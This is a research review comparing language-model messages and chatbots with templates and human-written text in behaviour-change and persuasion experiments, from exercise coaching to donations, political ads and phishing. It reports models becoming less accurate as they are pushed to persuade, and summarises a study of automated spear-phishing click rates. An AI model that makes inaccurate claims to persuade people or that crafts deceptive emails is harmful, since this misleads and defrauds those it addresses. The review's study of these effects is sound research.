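Jörke, Genc and colleagues (2026), in *Bloom*, compared two versions of an exercise app over four weeks. Twenty-six people used the full version, in which a chatbot coach called Beebo talked with them about their goals, helped them plan each week and wrote their notifications. Another 28 used a version without a language model, where they built their plans from a menu and received template notifications on the same schedule. Both versions tracked activity and showed a garden that grew as users completed their plans.

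The app without a model was a strong competitor because it already helped people plan, remember and track their exercise. Averaged over both groups, participants walked 1,680 more steps a day than in the three months before the study. The share who got the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week rose from 31 to 74 percent with Bloom and from 41 to 71 percent without the model. Because the study had no group without an app, these increases may be partly due to participants having volunteered, being paid to take part and knowing that researchers could see their data.

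Bloom showed no advantage in activity. The estimated increase in daily steps was 692 smaller than in the comparison group (standard error 432), so the data are consistent with anything from about 1,540 fewer steps to 150 more. For exercise time, the range is about 12 fewer minutes a day to 8 more. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm. Participants using Bloom seemed to maintain their activity better from week to week, but this difference was also uncertain.

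People's beliefs changed more than their activity did. Belief that their current activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points on a five-point scale with Bloom and by 0.8 without the model. Enjoyment of exercise rose by almost the same amount, 0.3 points with Bloom and 0.2 without the model, so the evidence that Bloom made exercise more enjoyable comes mainly from interviews. Jörke and colleagues didn't test any of the survey differences for statistical significance.

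They argue that such changes in outlook may help people stay active in the long run. One participant, for example, came to see digging in the garden as exercise. That could give someone the confidence to do more, but it could also persuade them that they already do enough.

People with Bloom spent 5.6 times as long in the app as people with the other version, but users of both mostly credited the plans, garden and notifications with keeping them active. Many liked that Beebo, the AI coach, had a gentle tone and would reschedule a missed session. Others wanted a coach who pushed harder, and one complained that "the AI kind of was talking me out of doing the work".

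### Is responsiveness the cause?

Hofer and colleagues conclude that their generated messages did better because they used what participants had written. This is the most likely explanation for the gap in ratings. All three methods of generating messages used the daily note, and they scored almost the same even though they differed in how they chose a technique and whether they used earlier messages. But the generated messages were also longer and more varied than the templates, and the study had no group in which the model wrote messages without seeing the note.

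The goal-setting trial comes closer, because it added feedback and suggestions to the same scripted steps. It suggests that a system has to do more than mention the user's topic. It also shows that responsiveness doesn't always make people like a system more. Attitudes towards the chatbot averaged 3.72 out of 5 with the scripted steps and 3.67 with generated feedback. Each person used only one chatbot, and the script's next question usually made sense whatever they had typed. The students in the exercise study, by contrast, had confided in an app that only sometimes answered them properly. Templates may therefore disappoint people most when an app invites them to open up or when they know it can do better.

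Responsiveness doesn't seem to be enough to change behaviour. Beebo was far more responsive than any of the weekly dormitory messages, yet only the dormitory trial showed a clear behavioural gain. This may be because students in the dormitory trial's comparison groups had no plan for saving electricity, while everyone in the Bloom study had a weekly exercise plan. If so, generated messages should help most where the existing templates don't tell people what to do next.

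Researchers could test both ideas by repeating the exercise study with three more groups. In one, a model would write messages without seeing the daily note. In another, software would use the note to pick the most suitable of several dozen prewritten replies. In the third, an app would send templates without ever asking for a note. The researchers would need to count steps as well as collect ratings.

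## Single generated messages against fixed text written by people

In the habit-change studies, generated messages differed from templates in more than their wording. A larger body of experiments removes most of the other differences. Some participants read a message written by a language model, others read one written by a person, and neither group can reply. Since a template is also text that people wrote in advance, these experiments come closer to testing the effect of wording alone.

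These experiments don't exactly match the comparison between generated messages and templates. Many of the human writers were members of the public, not the professionals an organisation might hire. A generated message sent unchanged to thousands of people is also fixed text, so many of these experiments test who should draft a message rather than whether every reader should get a new one.

### The average difference is close to zero

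*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons between models and people. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). On a 0 to 100 attitude scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is a lead of half a point, with an interval from about 1 point in people's favour to about 2 points in the models' favour.

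The individual results varied widely around this average, and chance would explain only about a quarter of that variation (I² was 76 percent). The studies covered vaccination messages, propaganda, policy arguments and a quiz, and they measured anything from ratings of a message to whether people did as the persuader wanted. Seven of the 12 comparisons used single messages. In the other five, both the model and the human held a conversation, so the average doesn't measure the effect of wording alone. The models did slightly worse with single messages than in conversation, by 0.05 standard deviations, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

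Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation with a formula that combined the type of model, the topic and the format. The formula accounted for 82 percent of the differences between studies, but they estimated its six numbers from only 12 results. GPT-3 also came out as more persuasive than its successor, GPT-4, the reverse of what they found when they compared the models without adjusting for topic and format. They warn that the formula may have fitted chance patterns.

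The models are also old. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and all seven single-message comparisons used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

### Arguments about policy

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. Participants gave their opinion of a policy, read a message and gave their opinion again. A control group read about something unrelated, such as the history of skiing. In the first two experiments, another group read arguments by members of the public.

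Generated messages raised support for a smoking ban by 3.6 points out of 100 compared with the control group, and human messages raised it by 3.4. For a ban on assault weapons, the gains were 1.8 points for generated messages and 2.4 for human ones. The confidence interval for that difference ran from 1.7 points in favour of human messages to 0.7 in favour of generated ones, so any advantage of generated text is probably small. In the third experiment, which had no human messages, generated messages raised support by 3.2 points across four other policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental leave.

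Some participants read a generated message that an earlier participant had picked from a set of five. Across the first two experiments, this selection added 0.9 points to the effect of generated messages, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). An organisation may therefore do a little better by having people choose among several generated drafts than by sending the first one.

The generated and human messages had similar effects but read differently. Across the first two experiments, readers judged the writers of generated messages to be better informed, more logical and less angry than the writers of human messages, but also less unique and less inclined to tell stories. Even so, in the assault weapons experiment, about 94 percent of those who read a generated message thought a human had written it.

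A much larger experiment, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined whether bigger models write more persuasive messages. It tested 720 messages from 24 models on 25,982 Americans. A message from a model of average size moved attitudes by 5.8 points. None of the models was significantly more persuasive than the researchers' own messages of 150 to 250 words.

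Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns. Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were about as persuasive as the largest, which the researchers assumed to have at least 300 billion. Their best-fitting curve implies that a model ten times larger than the largest would gain less than one point. Returns probably diminished because the leading models had already stopped making the mistakes that small models sometimes made, such as writing incoherently, straying from the topic or arguing for the wrong side. The forecast is based only on size, so it can't show what newer training methods have added since 2024.

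In the same data, the effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, after allowing for differences between models and issues, while the standard deviation between models was only 1.0 point. If human messages vary as much, a study with one generated message and one human message would have a standard error of about 4.8 points from the choice of messages, using the calculation given earlier. Most of the differences reported for policy messages are smaller than that.

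Professional writers are a harder test than members of the public. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, compared messages from political consultants with GPT-4's in an experiment with 4,955 Americans. The messages argued both sides of vaccine mandates, deportations and whether US elections are rigged. GPT-4 beat the consultants by 3.0 points when arguing for the stated positions and by 2.4 when arguing against them.

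This lead came from positions associated with the American right. GPT-4's messages against vaccine mandates, for example, were 6.3 points more persuasive than the consultants', but there was no detectable difference on positions associated with the left. The consultants may have written weaker messages for the right-leaning positions, since a model that was simply a better writer should have led on both sides. If so, other consultants might have done as well as GPT-4.

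### Advertisements and the penalty for detection

Two studies of phone advertisements are often more favourable to generated text, but they measured people's preferences, not their purchases. In the first, *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) showed 400 people one-line ads for an invented phone. GPT-3.5 wrote two of the ads and human writers wrote the other two. Each pair had one ad aimed at people high in openness to new experiences and one aimed at people high in neuroticism, a tendency to worry. When people saw all four ads together, 51.1 percent chose a generated ad and 48.9 percent chose a human-written one.

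This near tie combines two opposite results. Among ads for open people, the human-written one beat the generated one by 31.8 to 26.2 percent, while among ads for anxious people, the generated one won by 24.9 to 17.0 percent. Each category had only one ad of each kind, so a different pair could easily have changed the total.

The second study, with 800 people, used general principles of persuasion instead of personality. Each participant saw a generated ad and a human-made ad side by side and chose between them. Overall, 59.1 percent chose the generated ad. It won 63.0 percent of choices when both ads appealed to expert authority, 62.5 percent when they stressed the phone's popularity and 59.5 percent when they gave rational arguments. When they stressed limited availability, it won only 51.5 percent, which is no clear advantage. Meguellati and colleagues suggest that shoppers distrust "limited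 time only" offers whoever writes them.

The generated ads also had generated pictures, so the study doesn't test wording alone. Many participants said they chose an ad for its colours or for how well the picture suited the text. One of the researchers had also picked each generated ad from the output of three language models. The study shows that people preferred four particular generated ads, taken together, to four particular human-made ones.

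After choosing, participants guessed which ad was the work of AI, and 58.4 percent were right. Their choices looked like this:

| Guess about which ad was AI-made | Chose the generated ad | Chose the human-made ad |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 235 | 232 |
| Wrong | 238 | 95 |

Among participants who guessed wrongly which ad was AI-generated, 71.5 percent had chosen the generated ad, compared with 50.3 percent of those who guessed correctly. Meguellati and colleagues call this gap of 21.2 percentage points a detection penalty. They argue that people still prefer generated ads despite the penalty, because 50.3 percent is more than the 40.9 percent of all participants who chose a human-made ad. But those two percentages come from different groups. Participants who guessed correctly split almost evenly, with 235 choosing the generated ad and 232 the human-made one.

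Detection may not have caused the penalty. People chose an ad first and guessed which one was generated afterwards, so some may have decided that the ad they liked must be the human one. Comparing the four types of ad also gives no sign that detection reduced votes. Participants identified the generated ad most often when both ads stressed popularity (75.5 percent), yet that generated ad was among the most preferred. They identified it least often when the ads stressed limited availability (31.0 percent), and that generated ad did worst.

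### Appeals for donations

Real donations test persuasion better than stated preferences do. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments in which 658 and then 642 Americans read six short posts asking for donations to real cancer charities. Each person had a bonus of ten cents to keep or divide among the charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. Every participant saw both kinds without knowing which were which, and the researchers rotated the charities so that a popular charity couldn't favour either kind.

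In the first experiment, the human writers were 16 students and graduates with training in behavioural science. Generated posts received an average of 14.2 percent of the bonus, and human posts 12.7 percent. For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 164 members of the public, asked them to write some of their posts for people like themselves, and offered the writers of the ten most successful posts ten dollars each. The same generated posts received an average of 13.3 percent, and the new human posts 10.5 percent.

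The differences are small in absolute terms, at 0.15 and 0.28 cents per post, but they mean that generated posts raised 12 and 27 percent more. The result also came from hundreds of different texts instead of one or two. This makes it some of the best evidence that generated wording can influence behaviour more than human wording.

However, all six posts appeared on one page and competed for the same ten cents, so a larger gift to one charity usually left less for the others. The experiments show that generated appeals attract a larger share when people compare them with human ones. They can't show that people would give more in total if every charity switched to generated appeals. Caffier and colleagues also acknowledge that no professional fundraisers wrote the posts.

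### Replies to hate speech

*Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) describes the closest test of templates against generated messages, an experiment on 2,664 Twitter (now X) users who had posted hate speech. It tested counterspeech, which means replies that urge someone to reconsider a hateful post. Some users received one of five prewritten texts, chosen at random. Others received a reply to their specific post written by Llama 3, an open model from Meta. A control group received no reply. Each reply, prewritten or generated, either appealed to empathy or warned of the consequences of posting hate speech, such as damage to the user's reputation.

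Over the next two weeks, the researchers checked whether users deleted the post, how many more hateful posts they wrote and how toxic their language was. The prewritten warnings significantly reduced hate speech. The generated replies didn't reduce it and may have made matters worse.

In a separate survey of 500 people, generated and human warnings were equally likely to come across as warnings, so an inability to write recognisable warnings doesn't explain the model's failure. Bär and colleagues had noted before the experiment that readers may more easily recognise tailored messages as the work of AI, and that counterspeech can seem intrusive. Either could explain the failure, but the design can't separate them from the effect of the wording. Only the generated replies addressed the user's post, so separating authorship from context would have required generic replies by the model and tailored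 replies by people.

Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, provide only part of that comparison because a model wrote all of their replies. They used Llama 2, an older model, to answer toxic comments from political forums on Reddit. The basic version received only the comment. Others also received earlier messages in the conversation, the user's previous posts, or both, and some had extra training on examples of counterspeech or Reddit discussions. About 4,800 people rated replies from seven versions, and half of them could see the surrounding conversation.

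When raters saw only the comment and the reply, they judged replies from the version that had both the conversation and ten earlier posts by the user to be more suitable than the basic version's, and more likely to persuade the toxic user to be civil. When raters also saw the context, they rated only the version that used the conversation without the user's history as significantly more likely to persuade that user.

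Four other tailored versions did worse than the basic one, apparently because of their extra training. One of them received the same conversation and posts as the successful version. Yet 91 percent of its replies contained nothing that addressed the user's conduct, such as a request or an appeal to norms, and 9 percent were toxic themselves. None of the successful version's replies had either problem. They were also the longest of any of the seven versions, averaging 74 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 12 to 19 for the four unsuccessful versions. Length may therefore explain some of the difference in ratings.

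The raters were bystanders guessing how someone else would react, so their approval doesn't contradict the experiment on X, where people who had posted hate speech showed no improvement after tailored replies. A moderator choosing between the two methods should give more weight to the result from X, although it came from 2024 and a stronger model might write better replies.

### Does personalisation help?

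Generated messages are often thought promising because a model can fit each one to its reader at almost no cost. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) made an early and influential case for this in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, which reports four studies with 1,788 people. In the first, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone ads for opposite personalities, such as one for outgoing people and one for reserved people. Participants judged which ad in each pair was more effective, then took a personality test.

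People tended to favour the ad that suited their personality. In the first sample of 120, someone who was one standard deviation more extraverted than average leaned towards the ad for extraverts by 0.40 standard deviations. In a second sample of 471, the figure was 0.29. Openness and conscientiousness had similar effects, but agreeableness had none. The effects persisted when the researchers told people that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities.

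But both ads in each pair were personalised, so the comparison shows only that an ad written for someone's personality beats one written for the opposite personality. A good general ad, which is the template a company would otherwise use, might work just as well or better. For example, a reserved person who dislikes an ad about parties might like a general ad about the camera best.

The donation experiments compared personalised, wrongly personalised and generic posts. The personalised posts matched the reader's age group, sex, politics and religiosity. The wrongly personalised posts were written for someone who differed on all four, so an older, religious, right-leaning man would see an appeal meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman. In the first experiment, personalised posts raised more than wrongly personalised ones, but not significantly more than generic ones. In the second,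 personalised posts received 13.7 percent of the bonus, compared with 11.1 percent for generic posts and 11.0 percent for wrongly personalised ones.

A gain appeared only in the second experiment. Better personalisation by the model can't explain this, because the generated posts were the same in both. The new human writers, who were addressing people like themselves, may have personalised their messages better, or the difference may be chance.

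Ratings of the generated posts show a clearer penalty for mistakes. In the second experiment, participants gave generic posts 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, personalised posts 4.93 and wrongly personalised posts 4.55. The first experiment showed the same pattern. Ratings of human posts hardly depended on whether the writer had the right reader in mind, perhaps because people tailored their posts less obviously than the model did. The wrongly personalised posts had all four facts wrong, which is an extreme error, and a single wrong fact might lower ratings less. Still, a company with unreliable data about its customers could do worse with personalised messages than with generic ones.

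Tailored messages also had little advantage over general ones in other experiments. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues told GPT-4 to adopt the beliefs and language of Democrats or Republicans. When the party it imitated matched the reader's, its messages were not significantly more persuasive overall than its ordinary ones. The tailoring may have been too faint to have an effect, because participants recognised the intended party only 46 percent of the time. There was also no significant gain in the live test of travel ads described earlier.

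Meguellati and colleagues found that people who are open to new experiences gave the phone 4.14 out of 5 after reading the generated ad aimed at them, compared with 3.71 from everyone else. However, such people may like new phones whatever the ad says. With the ad aimed at anxious people, the intended readers rated the phone slightly lower than others did.

Personalisation can also use better information than age or personality. The successful replies in Cima and colleagues' experiment drew on what a user had written, which may be why they did somewhat better than generic ones. But that advantage appeared only in ratings. Replying to someone's own words is also partly a matter of responsiveness, which the comparison of fixed text with live conversation tests more directly.

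### Click rates for phishing emails

Phishing emails impersonate a trustworthy sender to trick people into clicking a link or giving away information. Clicks on them measure successful deception rather than reasoned agreement.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues randomly divided 101 people, mostly from universities, into four groups. Participants had agreed to receive marketing emails and learned the study's real purpose afterwards.

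| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 12% |
| One fixed email by human experts | 54% |
| Individually generated emails | 54% |
| Individually generated emails with human help | 56% |

The personalised generated emails had more than four times the click rate of the generic email, but most of that gap reflects how poorly the generic email suited its readers, rather than the benefit of personalisation. The experts' email did as well as the generated ones, even though it was a single text sent to everyone in its group with only the name changed. Heiding and colleagues expect that one fixed email would work less well with a larger and more varied audience.

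With about 25 people per group, the equal click rates don't show that the two methods are equally effective. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 28 percentage points in favour of the fixed email to 28 in favour of the generated ones.

*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared generated and human-written emails in three scenarios inside a large organisation. Click rates were similar overall. Staff clicked significantly more often on the generated email in only one scenario, so that difference may come from the particular emails used and not from whether they were generated or written by a person.

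## Live conversation against fixed text

On average, a single generated message persuades about as well as one written by a person. The advantage of a live conversation depends largely on the fixed text it is compared with. In the largest experiments, conversation moved opinions 40 to 50 percent further than a short message, but it had no advantage over a full page of public health information.

### Nine minutes of talk against 200 words

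The clearest evidence comes from the 2025 political experiments with 19 models, published in *Science* that December. Hackenburg and colleagues had models argue with some participants and gave others a 200-word persuasive message written by one of the same models. On a 100-point scale, talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further than reading its message. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points.

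The researchers also report these gains as percentages of the message's effect, 41% and 52%, so we can calculate the size of each effect. For GPT-4o, 2.94 / 0.41 gives about 7.2 points for the message, and therefore 10.1 for the conversation. For GPT-4.5, 3.60 / 0.52 gives 6.9 points for the message and 10.5 for the conversation. The short message alone had roughly two-thirds of the conversation's effect.

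Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while most adults can read 200 words in about a minute. People who talked to a model therefore spent much longer on the issue. They also put their own views into words and probably read many more arguments. Any of these could explain the gain, as could the model's ability to respond to what they wrote. Separating these explanations would require a group that spent nine minutes reading a longer text.

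### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. Across their eight persuasion strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of opinion change. At that rate, ten extra claims would account for GPT-4o's entire gain from conversation, though this estimate is rough because strategies that produce more claims also differ in other ways. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its 95 percent interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

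To check accuracy, the researchers had a model with web access score each claim from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 percent of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But three ways of making models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate:

- **Instructions.** Telling GPT-4.5 to use facts and evidence lowered its share of accurate claims from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. GPT-4o showed a similar drop.
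- **Choosing among drafts.** The researchers trained a separate model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the best prediction. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.
- **The developer's own training.** The version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the version from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

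The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable. Training open models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points, although it didn't make them significantly more persuasive.

False claims don't seem to explain why people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of pushing a model to produce as many supporting facts as it can.

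Inaccuracy is a substantial by-product, though. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They produced about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30 percent, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16 percent, or about one, were inaccurate.

### AI against expert persuaders

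Human persuaders can also answer objections, so comparing a model with them shows what it adds beyond the ability to reply. In their 2026 study of AI and expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited several kinds of people to argue about British policies by text. Some were tournament winners, roughly the top tenth of 1,154 online workers who had competed over four rounds. Others were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four former world champions. The study also recruited canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

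| Persuader | Number of people | Effect on opinions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | – | about 13 to 14 |

The effects are measured relative to a chat with an AI about a neutral topic. The AI's lead ranged from about 4 points over the coached debaters to 8 over ordinary workers. The AI led on all ten policies, and in the first two experiments no individual persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average.

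The coaching gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI. They could also see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 percent more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance.

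Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies did more to close the gap. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to about the same length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's. People stayed for as many turns with the slower AI as with the fast one, so shorter conversations don't explain the drop.

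Participants' ratings suggest that information is the reason. Under the limits, the AI's scores for the strength of its arguments and for how much people learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while scores for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent.

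But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The slower AI still made about 12 per conversation. The coached debaters made 1.6 more claims than before, a 54 percent increase, which implies that they went from about three to fewer than five. They matched the AI with less than half as many claims, so they may have chosen better ones or used them more skilfully.

Participants were also poor at noticing false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

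If much of the AI's advantage comes from supplying a lot of information quickly, a long fixed text should be able to reproduce part of it, since a leaflet can also contain 37 claims. The study had no fixed-text group; every persuader, human or AI, held a conversation.

### Raising real money

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the AI's advantage extended to donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and paid them £140 an hour to raise money for the charity by text. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

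Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave was 6 percentage points higher after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated more. When the researchers gave participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

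However, the stakes were low, and the researchers provided the money. The experiment used typed chat, where the AI's speed is an advantage, so the result may not carry over to doorstep conversations. It also doesn't show that the AI would have beaten a good fundraising letter, since nobody in the experiment received one.

### When a single message did as well

Three other studies compared conversation with fixed text and found little or no gain. The most informative is Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. They ran two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on the teaching of controversial topics in schools. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's existing view, in one of four ways:

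- a generic message
- a message personalised using the participant's background and political views
- a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case
- a six-turn conversation based on motivational interviewing, a counselling method that uses questions to help people find their own reasons to change

The control groups read or chatted about board games. Most of the persuasive approaches moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and neither personalisation nor conversation did significantly better than the generic message. The motivational interview was often the weakest approach and had no detectable effect on attitudes to immigration. The researchers had told the model not to introduce new arguments in the interview, so its poor result fits the idea that conversation persuades mainly by supplying information.

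These results and the gains that Hackenburg and colleagues found could both be right, although they seem to conflict. If the generic message had an effect of about 3 points and conversation increased it by 41 to 52 percent, the gain would be 1.2 to 1.6 points. Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points, so they might easily have missed a gain of that size.

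Their conversations were also shorter, lasting a few minutes at most. When they had a model summarise the main argument in each message and conversation, the summaries were very similar across the four approaches. This suggests that extra turns add less when they mostly develop the same point, though the conversations may still have contained additional facts.

Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, ran a smaller test in Hebrew with 200 people. Participants answered five yes-or-no questions about Israeli policy, such as whether to tax fatty foods, then either read a paragraph on each or discussed them all on Telegram. With GPT-4, people changed 18.4 percent of their answers after reading and 19.2 percent after talking. With a human, the figures were 21.2 and 23.6 percent.

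Each group had only 50 people, and a yes-or-no answer records a change of opinion only if the person switches sides. The partner's opinions were random, so many participants were talking to someone who already agreed with them. The study also had no group without a persuader, so it can't show how many answers people would have changed anyway. It gives no sign of a large benefit from conversation, but it could not have detected a modest one.

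The third study, *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), assigned each of 266 people one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS. One group read a statement opposing their view and could search the web. The other two groups debated a chatbot that took the opposing side, and in one of these the chatbot also had personal information about the participant. Everyone spent at least ten minutes on the task, which makes the comparison fairer on time than most.

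On a five-point scale, opinions changed by an average of 0.75 points after the statement, 0.87 after the ordinary chatbot and 0.93 after the personalised one. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues conclude that people's opinions barely shifted, but their measure doesn't show whether the chatbots persuaded anyone, because it counts someone who moved a point towards the chatbot's view the same as someone who moved a point away. Random variation between a person's two answers also increases the measured change.

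With just over 80 people in each group, the study was also too small to detect a gain like the one in the *Science* experiments. The chatbots themselves moved towards the participants' side by more than a point on average during the debate, which makes the study a weak test of how persuasive conversation can be.

### Chatbots against public health information

A health agency usually already has a web page or leaflet, so it needs to know whether a chatbot would do better. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada. Their children were eligible for the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a cause of cervical and throat cancers, but had not received it as far as the parents knew.

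One group of parents read about 600 to 700 words of official information from their own country. Two groups talked to GPT-4o, which had been given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. With one group, it replied in its usual style and wrote an average of 821 words per conversation. With the other, it wrote no more than three sentences at a time and averaged 373 words. Reading and chatting both lasted at least three minutes. A fourth group received nothing.

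| Group | Immediate effect on intention to vaccinate | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official information | 0.53 | Detectable | Detectable (0.17) |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| Chatbot, short replies | 0.33 | Detectable | Not detectable |

The effects are in standard deviations, relative to parents who received nothing. Immediately afterwards, the official text did at least as well as either chatbot, and after 45 days only its effect was still detectable. That doesn't prove its effect lasted longer, because one approach's effect can be statistically significant and another's narrowly miss significance even when they differ little. The trial also had fewer participants than planned. The safer conclusion is that the chatbots showed no advantage at any point.

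None of the approaches increased the number of parents who reported having their child vaccinated, or the number of Americans who clicked a link to book an appointment. Arranging a vaccination takes time, so 45 days may have been too short. But Sehgal and colleagues rightly give these results more weight than the changes in intention.

If the study had not measured these outcomes, some of the chatbot's qualities would have looked like successes. Parents found the usual-style chatbot more empathetic than the official text and chose to spend 69 seconds longer with it. However, 39 and 33 parents in the two chatbot groups opened the second survey but never answered the main question, compared with 9 in the reading group. The researchers estimated the missing answers statistically.

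Two other HPV trials had better results, but Sehgal and colleagues point out that those trials used weaker comparisons. In an American trial, a GPT-4 chatbot raised vaccination intentions more than an official brochure did, but parents spent much longer with the chatbot and answered the final questions in the same session. In a Chinese trial in schools, parents who could use a chatbot for two weeks were much more likely to book or obtain the vaccination than parents who received nothing. This suggests that a chatbot can change behaviour, but the trial didn't test whether it works better than a good leaflet.

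The HPV trial and the *Science* experiments used the same family of model but different fixed texts. The official information in the HPV trial was about three times as long as the 200-word political message, and parents had to spend at least three minutes on it. The topics and audiences also differed, so length may not explain the difference in results. Still, an organisation that already has a thorough, readable text should expect less benefit from a chatbot than one that has only a short message.

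### Campaign advertisements

Political campaigns mostly use advertisements, and two sets of experiments from the same group reached opposite conclusions about whether chatbots are more persuasive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports the earlier set, which involved 10,417 Americans and found no advantage for chatbots. The researchers first compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video in which a teacher argues that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that state residents pay. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved attitudes by 0.36 and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20.

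They then compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 30- to 60-second advertisements on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Almost the same share of people supported the advertised position after either one. The advertisements did better by 0.06 points on the five-point scale.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. This time the chatbots were more persuasive than the advertisements. On immigration, conversations with four of the models raised support for the policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9.

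Several things had changed between the two:

| | 2025 experiments | 2026 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Seven newer models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI |
| Instructions | Build rapport, listen and show compassion, following research on canvassing | Either simply persuade, or persuade with facts and evidence |
| Chatbot's words per conversation (median) | 258 and 281 | 614 and 757 |
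| Fixed alternative | A three-minute video, then short advertisements | Short advertisements |

The newer chatbots wrote more than twice as much, so better models, different instructions and more text could each explain the improvement. Giving the old instructions to a new model would help separate these explanations, but neither set of experiments did this.

The comparison with advertisements is also narrower than it may appear, because only the immigration experiment had its own advertisement group, and that experiment included four of the seven models. A technical fault turned the minimum-wage advertisement into a blank page, so the researchers used the result from 2025 and adjusted it for differences between the two samples. The adjustment lowered the advertisement's effect from 9.7 to 5.9 points, which widened the chatbots' lead from about 4 points to nearly 8. The second experiment,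 which tested newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had no advertisement group.

The 2026 results also complicate the idea that information persuades people. Chen and colleagues reused the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* experiments, which told the model to rely on facts. On average, it worked no better than simply telling the model to persuade. It helped Claude and Grok slightly but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points.

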